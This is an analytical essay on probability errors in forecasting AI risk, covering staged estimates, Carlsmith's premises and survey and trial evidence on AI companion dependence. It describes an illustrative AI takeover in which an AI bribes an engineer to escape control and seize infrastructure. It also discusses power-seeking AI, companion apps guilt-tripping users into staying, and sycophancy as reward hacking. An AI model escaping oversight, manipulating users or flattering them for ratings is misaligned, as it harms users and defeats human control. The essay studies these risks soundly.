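| Average estimate out of 100 people like Linda | Bank tellers | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
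| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001, one extra item | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2001, no extra items | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 2001, five extra items | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021, no extra items | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

The larger sample counts against Kahneman's suggestion that judging one item alone protects people from the error, and against the idea that they misread "and". But the error did not appear for James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family. Participants estimated that 18 in 100 people like him were Republicans and that 15 were both Republicans and artists. The contrast between artists and Republicans may be too small in James's case, an explanation that Mellers and colleagues had proposed for a similar result of their own. In the 2021 experiment, participants thought artists were about twice as common as Republicans among people like James, but feminists were about six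 times as common as bank tellers among people like Linda.

The Linda problem still produces the effect. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) found it in a survey of 2,058 Americans that showed the two descriptions to different people. They found it again when the same people answered a second time about three weeks later.

People make the error less often when they can calculate the odds. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, describe a game in which a single player wins by drawing a blue chip, while a team of two wins only if both members draw one. Participants know how many chips of each colour everyone has. In an earlier study of this game, between 9% and 29% of adults thought the team was more likely to win when it was not. Marshall and Meins found that thinking aloud reduced adults' errors about people like Linda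 but not their errors in the game. Judging AI scenarios is more like answering questions about Linda than playing the game, because nobody can calculate the odds from known counts.

### Listing the ways something could happen

Detail can also raise the judged probability of a broad outcome. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained how in 1994 with support theory. On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different numbers. Each description has some degree of support, written s, which reflects the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

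s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

"An AI disaster" and "an AI disaster caused by a cyberattack, an engineered disease, a war or anything else" describe the same event. People tend to judge the second more probable, because the list reminds them of causes they had forgotten and makes the others easier to picture. If they estimate the probability of each cause separately, the total can exceed their estimate for an AI disaster of any kind.

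Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to an AI disaster of any kind. Asked about its main cause, the forecaster gives 5% to a cyberattack, 4% to a disease, 3% to a war and 4% to everything else. A disaster has only one main cause, so the four numbers should add up to 10%, but they add up to 16%. The forecaster may have overrated each cause while thinking about it, or may have set the 10% too low because some causes did not come to mind.

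In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reports the same effect in political experts. After working through detailed scenarios, such as ways Quebec might leave Canada, they raised their probabilities for the outcomes they had imagined. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes then added up to more than 100%. The effect was stronger in the flexible thinkers he calls foxes, who usually forecast better than hedgehogs, his name for experts devoted to one big idea. The foxes' open-mindedness made it easier for them to believe many stories at once. This effect can also affect researchers who have spent years writing out AI takeover routes or listing ways chatbots could harm teenagers.

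### Which details does an AI story need?

None of these experiments were about AI, so applying their results to AI scenarios is an inference. In his 2007 essay *Burdensome Details*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, drew on the conjunction fallacy to argue that forecasters should feel every added detail as a burden that needs its own support. This is good advice for details that could be false while the rest of the story is true, but stating a detail that the outcome already requires doesn't make the scenario less probable.

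A reader can tell which details a conclusion depends on by removing each one and checking whether the conclusion could still come true. Suppose a story begins in March 2031, when an AI bribes an engineer to let it out of a company's computers. It then empties several banks and seizes control of the power grid. For humans to lose control to this AI, it must be capable enough, it must pursue control, and people must fail to stop it. Humans could still lose control if the month were different or the AI never robbed the banks. The AI does have to escape its developers' control somehow, but bribery is only one way to do that, so a forecaster should estimate the probability that it escapes by any means.

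If a forecaster gives 5% to an AI takeover by 2040 and thinks that a fifth of takeovers would start with a bribed engineer, the version with the bribe has a probability of 1%. If a tenth of those would start in 2031, adding the year lowers it to 0.1%. A critic who proves that no engineer will ever take a bribe removes the 1% but leaves the 4% for other takeovers. Likewise, each added detail makes a month-by-month narrative such as *AI 2027* less probable, but refuting one detail doesn't rule out the broader outcome.

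Stories about slow harms have decorative details too. For example, a story might describe a fourteen-year-old who talks to an AI companion until three every morning, loses her friends and fails her exams while a bill to restrict such products dies in committee. Her age and her exams make the harm easy to imagine, but they are little evidence of how many people suffer it. Regulation could also stay weak in many ways other than this bill failing. The story resembles what many readers already believe about social media, which can make it feel probable, much as Linda's description makes "feminist bank teller" seem more probable than "bank teller".

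Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging probability by scenarios favours an outcome that follows from one chain of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. This bias favours a takeover told as a single plan over a diffuse harm with many small causes. It favours the slow harm instead when someone compares a detailed story, such as the fourteen-year-old's, with "something goes badly wrong with advanced AI". A fair comparison gives both sides the same amount of detail, or reduces both to the assumptions they need.

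Writers still have good reasons to be specific. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% is less likely to come true than one of 3% to 12%, but it is more useful. A detailed AI scenario can likewise tell people what to watch for.

The health survey suggests a better way to ask for the numbers. In one version, 65% of students made the error of giving a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had suffered a heart attack than for all men who had suffered one. The error rate fell to 31% when students first estimated the percentage of men over 55, to 25% when they estimated numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes. A forecaster could imagine 100 equally likely futures, count those in which addictive AI products spread and those in which regulation stays weak, and then count those in which both happen. Counting is not enough to prevent the error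 if each person judges only one description, as the 2021 participants did. Someone who makes all three counts may still get them badly wrong, because consistent numbers can rest on a poor guess about what legislators will do.

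## Can splitting a scenario into steps make it look too improbable?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each stage, which put his chance of passing all six at no more than 0.5⁶, or a little under 2%. Gizmodo also reports the 2% figure from a podcast that month. Trump won the nomination, and in 2016 Silver wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong" (Business Insider, *NATE SILVER*).

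Eliezer Yudkowsky considers the estimate an example of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a forecaster lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a number that is too small. Arbital's reference page *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that people can make almost any outcome look improbable this way, including ones that actually happen. Yudkowsky calls the approach "a doomed methodology" and recommends never using it. If he is right, a low probability for an AI takeover or a slow harm is not trustworthy when it comes from multiplying the probabilities of six assumptions.

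Trump's victory alone is weak evidence for this, since events with a 2% probability sometimes happen. Arbital accepts that a low estimate in August 2015 may have been reasonable. Better evidence comes from late March 2016, when Trump had passed four stages and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied only 25% for the two remaining stages. This suggests that his last two figures were too low, although the comparison is imperfect because traders in March also knew how Trump had passed the first four stages. Correcting only those two figures would have raised Silver's estimate from 1.6% to 4.7%, so the estimate was low mainly because of the first four.

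### Where the inputs go wrong

The chain rule of probability is a theorem, so multiplying the steps' conditional probabilities gives the right answer whenever each of them is right. If the product is too low, the forecaster must have used the wrong steps or the wrong numbers. Defenders of staged estimates jokingly call the belief that the rule is false the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy".

Silver's endgame step, a fight at the party convention, turned out to be unnecessary because Trump collected enough delegates to avoid one. The factor for that step should have been the probability that Trump either avoided a fight or won it. If a fight had a 40% chance of happening and Trump had a 50% chance of winning it, that factor would have been 0.8 rather than 0.5.

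Forecasters also fail to update on the earlier steps having happened when they estimate the later ones. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. Before any flips, each flip has a 75% chance of landing heads, and multiplying the six chances together gives 18%. The true probability of six heads is about 51%, because each head makes it more likely that the coin is two-headed. After five heads, it almost certainly is, so the sixth flip has a 98% chance of landing heads.

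Silver knew that the probabilities had to be conditional. According to Arbital, such probabilities are hard to estimate because people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one. Someone who expected Trump to fade had to imagine a world in which he hadn't, and in that world their whole theory of the race was probably wrong. The stages were also directly linked. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* points out that by January 2016 Trump had lasted long enough for the party's nomination rules to work in his favour.

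A forecaster who ignores earlier steps when judging later ones can make the combined probability too high as well as too low. If AI systems caused a trillion dollars of damage, frightened governments might shut many of them down, which would make a complete takeover less likely. But the disaster would also be evidence that the systems were powerful and hard to contain, which would make a takeover more likely.

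The other common mistake is to avoid extreme numbers. If someone splits an outcome with a true probability of 90% into ten steps, the conditional probabilities have to average about 99%. A forecaster who has read about overconfidence and never goes above 90% will get at most 35%. The markets' 75% for Trump in March 2016 would have required something like 80% for winning enough delegates and 90% for then getting through the convention, which could easily have sounded reckless. Arbital adds that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

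Yudkowsky's remedy of giving up the method altogether has drawbacks. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends a staged estimate he had made of cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He wanted it to work, and before building the model he chose the probability at which he would sign up, but his estimate came out lower. He argues that people have little to go on when they estimate something large and uncertain directly, and that listing the steps makes them think each one through. He says it also helps counter the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's plans to go more smoothly than they do.

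### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known staged estimate of AI risk comes from Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on the subject. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. Carlsmith reported their answers, as they stood in May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

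| Premise, assuming all the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands how to gain power, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Versions that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
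| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | about 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage objection. He called his result a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, because one could happen even if some of the premises were false. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He thought these other routes might add a percentage point or two. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

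The 5% estimate was never very stable. When Carlsmith used low and then high probabilities for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing this gave no new probabilities for the premises, but modest increases would have been enough. Probabilities of 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46% for the first five, with the sixth unchanged, give 10%.

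In the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one reader objected that the report's 5% estimate means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident. Restating the estimate this way can make a forecaster notice that they don't really believe it, though it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. Carlsmith replied to the general worry about splitting a scenario into steps by saying that an argument with very few premises can obscure how many things must be true for it to hold.

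Twelve reviewers of the report gave overall estimates, with a median of about 3%. The lowest, from David Thorstad, was 0.00002%, and the highest, from Nate Soares, was above 77%. At least one reviewer was willing to give extreme probabilities for individual premises, since Thorstad gave 0.1% for premise 3 and 0.5% for premise 5.

Nine reviewers gave probabilities for all six premises, and eight of them made an overall estimate close to the product of those probabilities. They may have calculated the overall estimate by multiplying, so the match doesn't show that a direct judgement would have agreed. The exception was Daniel Kokotajlo, whose six figures multiply to 44% but whose overall estimate was 65%. He and Soares both raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern.

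Reviewers who gave one premise a high probability also tended to give others high probabilities. With so few reviewers, this pattern is only suggestive, and it doesn't prove that any of them forgot to condition each estimate on the earlier premises. It may reflect general attitudes, such as how much a person trusts institutions to react in time. Someone who doubts the early premises should perhaps revise that attitude too when assuming those premises are true, which is much harder than changing one number.

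The pattern also affects how to combine people's answers. Averaging the nine reviewers' figures for each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%, while multiplying each reviewer's figures and then averaging the nine products gives 11%. The first method gives about half the risk because averaging each premise separately ignores that some reviewers gave high figures for every premise.

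Multiplying medians can also make a scenario look too improbable. Suppose one forecaster gives two steps probabilities of 90% and 20%, a second gives them 20% and 90%, and a third gives both 20%. The median for each step is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%, even though two of the three forecasters put the whole scenario at 18%. The gap between the superforecasters' 0.2% and their overall 1% could have arisen this way, without any of them committing the fallacy.

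Splitting the scenario did reveal where the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, and his to 21%. For the last three, theirs multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. So they mainly disagreed about what happens once dangerous systems are in use, which the overall estimates of 1% and 5% don't show. Part of that disagreement was about values rather than forecasting, because premise 6 is about how bad it would be for AI to permanently displace humans from power.

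Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how much their forecasting record matters for questions decades away. All these estimates date from 2021 to 2023. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the first premise in particular needs a new estimate.

### The same mistake with routes instead of steps

Listing many routes to an outcome can make it look too probable, and reluctance to give extreme numbers adds to the error. Suppose ten independent routes lead to an AI disaster, each with a true probability of 1%. The chance that at least one happens is just under 10%. If a forecaster gives each route 5% because they are reluctant to go lower, the total rises to about 40%.

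People seldom do this with explicit numbers. More often, a writer says that AI could go wrong in many ways and lets readers conclude that one of them will probably happen. Such arguments, including Soares's case that AI ruin is disjunctive, still need a probability for each route. A critic of AI companions who lists loneliness, lost sleep, neglected schoolwork and broken friendships also needs a probability for each, especially because many of the same users would suffer all four.

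Splitting survival into steps can also exaggerate danger. Suppose someone argues that humanity must solve ten problems to survive advanced AI and has a 90% chance of solving each, so its chance of survival is only 35%. The objections to Silver's estimate apply here too. Some of the problems may not need solving. A society that has solved nine is probably better than average at solving the tenth. And 90% may only be the highest number the person making the argument felt comfortable giving.

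### When the steps themselves are uncertain

Carlsmith gave one number for each premise, though he was far from sure of any of them. Ignoring that kind of uncertainty produced the Fermi paradox in astronomy. Many published estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy are large, yet astronomers have found none. These estimates come from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears.

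In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) trace the puzzle to single best guesses. In their simplified example, the chance of a civilisation arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Setting every factor to its middle value, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of it having none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor at random from its range, 21.45% of the simulated galaxies were empty. The expected number is still 100, because a minority of very crowded galaxies makes up for the empty ones.

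They also drew at random from the published estimates of each factor in the real equation. The average result was 53 million civilisations, but 30% of the results were below one.

Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* applied this method to AI. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumed someone had already built artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). He then generated 5,000 forecasts, taking each step's probability from a randomly chosen respondent. The risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was below 3% in about half of the forecasts and 50% or more in about 5% of them.

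The results lean so heavily towards low risk because a high probability at one step can't make up for a low one at another. Multiplying four steps at 60% and one at 10% gives about 1.3%. Adding a step at 100%, the highest possible probability, leaves the result unchanged.

Bates's best estimate is 1.6%, the geometric mean of the artificial forecasts. Their ordinary average was close to the 15% that the sponsor of his essay contest had suggested. The choice of average matters more here than any of the survey's findings.

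Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%. The geometric mean is 1.7%, but the forecaster's probability of catastrophe is the ordinary average, about 15%. An insurer who set prices using 1.7% would expect to lose money. The geometric mean is easier to defend when the numbers are different people's opinions about the same question. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, one reader defends a similar average, the geometric mean of odds, as a good default for combining the forecasts of equally informed people, but notes that Toby Ord, who co-wrote the Fermi paper, had argued against that view. This defence doesn't fit Bates's case well, because he assembled his 5,000 forecasts from different people's answers, and most of them didn't match any one person's views. Mixing the answers also removed any tendency for the same person to be worried at every step.

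The Fermi result doesn't carry over to AI in the way the 1.6% figure implies. Sandberg and colleagues asked whether any of 100 billion stars had produced a civilisation, and the spread of possible values greatly changes the answer to that question. An AI catastrophe by a given date happens once or not at all. If the uncertainties about the steps are independent, its probability is the product of the average figures for each step. If they share a cause, as in the lax-climate example, the probability is higher than that product.

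Bates makes a stronger point when he says that an average can hide two very different situations, and that finding out which one we are in would be very useful. In his survey, the most informative question was whether people could contain a misbehaving AI. He also took the list of steps as given, and warned that his results hold only if that structure is right.

His respondents had also estimated the probability of the catastrophe directly. Those estimates averaged 23.2%, while their average estimates for the individual steps multiply to 18.7%. Among the 14 self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Both gaps are in the direction we would expect from the multiple-stage fallacy, but they could also exist because the same people gave high estimates at every step, or because the direct question covered routes that the steps left out.

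Some critics doubt that a single probability can express this kind of uncertainty. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, and as many as four could. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the probability of a star at one in three. Similarly, a forecaster who says 25% may have solid evidence both for and against a catastrophe, or almost none for either, so Lohn proposes asking experts to rate the strength of the evidence on each side separately. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further, accepting such forecasts as academic work but not as grounds for burdensome restrictions on people's freedom. Both objections apply to direct guesses as well as staged estimates, since a direct guess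 of 25% also doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

### How to make a staged estimate

This example illustrates the safeguards with invented numbers. A forecaster wants to estimate the probability that AI companions will do serious, lasting harm to tens of millions of people by 2045. The forecaster writes down a direct estimate of 20% before listing any steps, so that the steps can't influence it.

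The first list has six steps: companions become popular, teenagers adopt them first, companies tune them to hold attention, legislators pass no effective law, courts dismiss the lawsuits, and serious harm follows. If each step is given a probability of 50%, the product is 1.6%.

The forecaster then removes any step the outcome doesn't require. AI companions could spread through adults first, so the forecaster drops the step about teenagers, and the product of the remaining probabilities rises to 3.1%.

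The forecaster next rewrites each remaining step as a question that assumes the earlier ones have happened. If companions have become popular, companies have probably tuned them to hold attention, because that is one way to make a product popular, so the forecaster raises this step to 80%. If legislators have failed to act, the industry probably has money and political friends, so the forecaster puts the chance that courts throw out the lawsuits at 70%. Popularity, legislators' failure to act and serious harm stay at 50% each. Multiplying the five probabilities now gives 7%.

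So far the forecaster has estimated only one route. Serious harm might also happen under a badly drafted law, after successful lawsuits that came too late, or through products that nobody had tuned for attention. The forecaster gives a 5% chance that harm happens even though at least one of the listed steps fails. This can't overlap with the main route, in which every step holds, so the two probabilities add up to 12%.

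That leaves a gap between 12% and the direct estimate of 20%. Good Judgment asked its superforecasters to make the same comparison and say which of their two answers was higher. Working out which steps would have to change to close the gap is more useful than averaging the two numbers, which would hide the reason for it. Raising popularity to 90% and serious harm to 60% would bring the total to 20%. If the forecaster finds those figures believable, the original ones were too low. Otherwise, the 20% was too high, perhaps because the forecaster had a vivid story in mind.

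## How likely are addictive AI products to spread and do serious harm?

The last section's forecast about AI companions used invented probabilities. There is some real evidence for the first half of that scenario, which requires three assumptions to all be true: many people use AI companions or ordinary chatbots heavily, a substantial share of them find it hard to stop, and the use seriously harms them or their society. Using chatbots for company is already common. So far, only a small minority of users seem to become strongly attached, and researchers disagree about how much harm results.

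### How many people use chatbots for company?

One in three people aged 15 to 22 uses AI for company, according to a survey by the polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) reports that the survey covered 15,925 people in 16 countries, and that half of those who use AI every day use it for company. In 14 of the countries the researchers did not pick respondents at random, so the result may not hold for young people in general.

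Older people do this much less. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* gives these figures from a survey of American adults in February 2026:

| Age | Ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice | Ever use them for companionship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 20% | 7% |
| 30–49 | 13% | 6% |
| 50–64 | 4% | 2% |
| 65 and over | 2% | 1% |

For all adults, Pew Research Center puts the two shares at 10% and 4%. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with chatbots. The share was close to 40% among adults under 50, according to iDNES.cz's *Přibývá lidí, kteří sdílejí s umělou inteligencí osobní informace*. The Elon survey's category includes people who ask for relationship advice or want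 to be entertained, which probably explains much of the gap between its 27% and Pew's 4%.

Figures for children vary even more. In February, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reported Pew's finding that 12% of American teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice. A survey of more than 5,000 tweens and teens, published in October by the JED Foundation, a mental health organisation, found that about 58% turn to chatbots when they are sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed (Chatterjee, 2026, *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*). Those feelings include a lot of ordinary worry. A 15-year-old quoted in KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK because he was afraid of failing a chemistry test.

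Ten percent of American adults is more than 25 million people, so occasional use for comfort is already widespread. But the scenario requires heavy use, which these surveys did not measure. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) notes that many companion apps have sessions as long as those of gaming platforms but lose many of their users in the long run. An app can grow quickly even if most of the people who try it get bored and leave.

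### Why chatbots hold people's attention

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, all of which bring in more when people stay longer. To test how the apps respond when a user tries to leave, De Freitas and colleagues had an AI model play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used guilt, a teaser or some other pressure to stay, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did this, so the behaviour is avoidable.

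De Freitas and colleagues then tried such replies on 1,161 American adults who had just chatted with a bot for 15 minutes. People stayed for 16 seconds on average after a plain goodbye, and for 98 seconds after the bot said it wanted to tell them one more thing. The researchers describe the largest increase in engagement as fourteenfold, which makes the effect sound bigger than an extra 82 seconds does. People stayed because of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people more inclined to give up the app, so a company that uses them may lose customers.

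Chatbots can learn to flatter people without anyone planning it. In part of the training, people score or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the second model rates highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them and praise them, the chatbot will learn to agree and praise, which researchers call sycophancy. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) discusses sycophancy as a form of "social reward hacking", in which a system exploits human social cues to get better ratings.

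In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and the new version praised users extravagantly and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Ordinary product development had made a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users more flattering, but complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the update in less than a week. Slower changes that nobody notices would be harder to reverse.

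Some users grew attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, people protested that they had lost a friend or confidant, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, again despite protests. Users of Replika, a companion app, had earlier reported something like grief when the app removed erotic role play.

Protesters are not typical users, so a survey is a better guide to how common such attachment is. Elon's researchers asked 1,000 people who use chatbots socially or emotionally how they would feel if they could no longer discuss personal matters with AI. Asharq Al-Awsat's *ازدياد شعبية «رفقاء الذكاء الاصطناعي» في أميركا* reports that 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a little and 36% not at all.

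Memory and personalisation may strengthen the attachment. A chatbot that remembers past conversations can tailor its answers to a user, who would lose that history by switching to a competitor. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied users of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. People who used the app more intensively at the start used it more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers adjusted for initial companionship use. This suggests that the habit builds over time, although the study did not isolate the effect of memory.

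### How many users find it hard to stop?

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial of chatbot dependence, described by Fang and colleagues. For four weeks, 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's own choice).

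Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier (regression coefficient 0.03), socialised less with real people (−0.05), and reported more emotional dependence (0.10) and more compulsive use (0.04). But participants chose how much time to spend, so these results cannot show that the extra time caused the problems. Average dependence was also low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

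The comparisons based on random assignment are less alarming. People talked to the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. Yet when Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent, the engaging voice was associated with less dependence than text (coefficient −0.11) and slightly less loneliness (−0.03). These advantages shrank with longer daily use. Personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness than freely chosen ones (0.03) but less dependence (−0.06). However, the voice affected how long people talked, and adjusting for something the treatment changes can distort the results.

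The trial is also weak evidence about people who spend hours a day with a companion, as in the scenario. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. More than 60% of the 2,539 people recruited did not complete the study. Loneliness fell slightly among participants overall, but the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays might explain the fall.

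Phang and colleagues also ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million everyday ChatGPT conversations to find signs of loneliness, affection, dependence and the like. Most of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode rarely or never showed most of these signs, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over time the signs mostly held steady or declined, but they increased for a few people.

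OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI chose the criteria itself, and the share could be much higher on apps built for companionship.

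Many people do stop using these products. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed 439 Character.AI users again after about a year, 108, or about a quarter, had quit. The true share may be lower, because heavy users were less likely to quit or to answer the second survey.

Researchers disagree over whether to call any of this addiction. The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder, which involves impaired control over gaming and continued play despite harm, but it has no equivalent diagnosis for chatbot use. De Freitas and colleagues concede that companion apps may not rely on the reward mechanisms traditionally linked to addiction, but argue that the outcome can still be similar because people stay longer than they intended. Fang and colleagues caution that heavy use alone does not explain how people fare, citing research on online games in which deeply involved players did better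 than lonely people who played more casually.

Questionnaires can also exaggerate the problem. *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire* (Satchell and colleagues, 2020) reworded questions from social media addiction scales to ask about spending time with friends. The usual scoring method then classified 69% of participants as addicted to their friends. Someone who looks forward to talking to a chatbot and misses it when it is gone may likewise just be attached to it. The scenario requires people who keep using a chatbot although it harms them and who struggle to cut down, and there is no good estimate yet of how many people do.

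### Does heavy use cause loneliness or follow from it?

In the Gallup survey, young people who use AI for company were more likely to report feeling lonely. The JED Foundation found that children who turn to chatbots when distressed report worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Researchers on both projects say they cannot tell whether chatbots contribute to these problems or whether children who already have these problems are more likely to use chatbots.

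Following the same people over time helps separate the two explanations. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. When people's social use of chatbots rose, their loneliness, measured by a single question about emotional isolation, tended to rise afterwards. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected used chatbots more later on, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution. Preliminary results from the psychologist Anne Maheux and her colleagues also suggest that middle schoolers who use chatbots for company grow lonelier over time.

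The Character.AI study estimated a very small harm. People whose initial use was one standard deviation above average tended to keep using the app more, and this was linked to well-being about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. (In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average.) Zhang and colleagues found no significant direct link between early use and later well-being. Continued use was associated with less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of its link with lower well-being. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so some people may have turned to the app because they had become unhappy and stopped going out.

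Short trials comparing people who talk to an AI companion with people who do something else tend to find benefits or no effect. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube. Participants who used a companion over a week felt less lonely after each use. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which students with a wellness companion had better well-being by the end than students without one, and another study in which daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen student. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games for three weeks and found no significant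 overall effect on their social health or relationships, though a trial of that size could easily miss a small effect.

These findings could all be correct. Maheux theorizes that chatbots help people through difficult moments but gradually weaken their ability to handle everyday problems themselves. If so, a trial lasting a few weeks would show the relief but not the later damage. The observational studies could also show harm that chatbots didn't cause, if people turn to chatbots when their lives are getting worse. Assigning people to heavy use for a year would settle much of this but would be hard to justify ethically. Researchers could instead pay heavy users to stop for several months and see whether they become less lonely.

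The average effect could also hide large differences between people. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from AI companions. By contrast, a Japanese study cited in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* found that the link between companion use and higher well-being was strongest among very lonely people. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older adults in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely, but that those users who depended on it emotionally were lonelier.

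Suppose 90% of users gain 0.05 standard deviations of well-being and 10% lose 0.5. The average change is close to zero, but one user in ten is considerably worse off. A small average effect is therefore weak evidence against serious harm to a minority.

### From some users to a whole society

If one in a hundred of the American adults who use chatbots for emotional support became seriously worse off, that would be more than 250,000 people. This would be a serious public health problem, but most people's lives would go on much as before.

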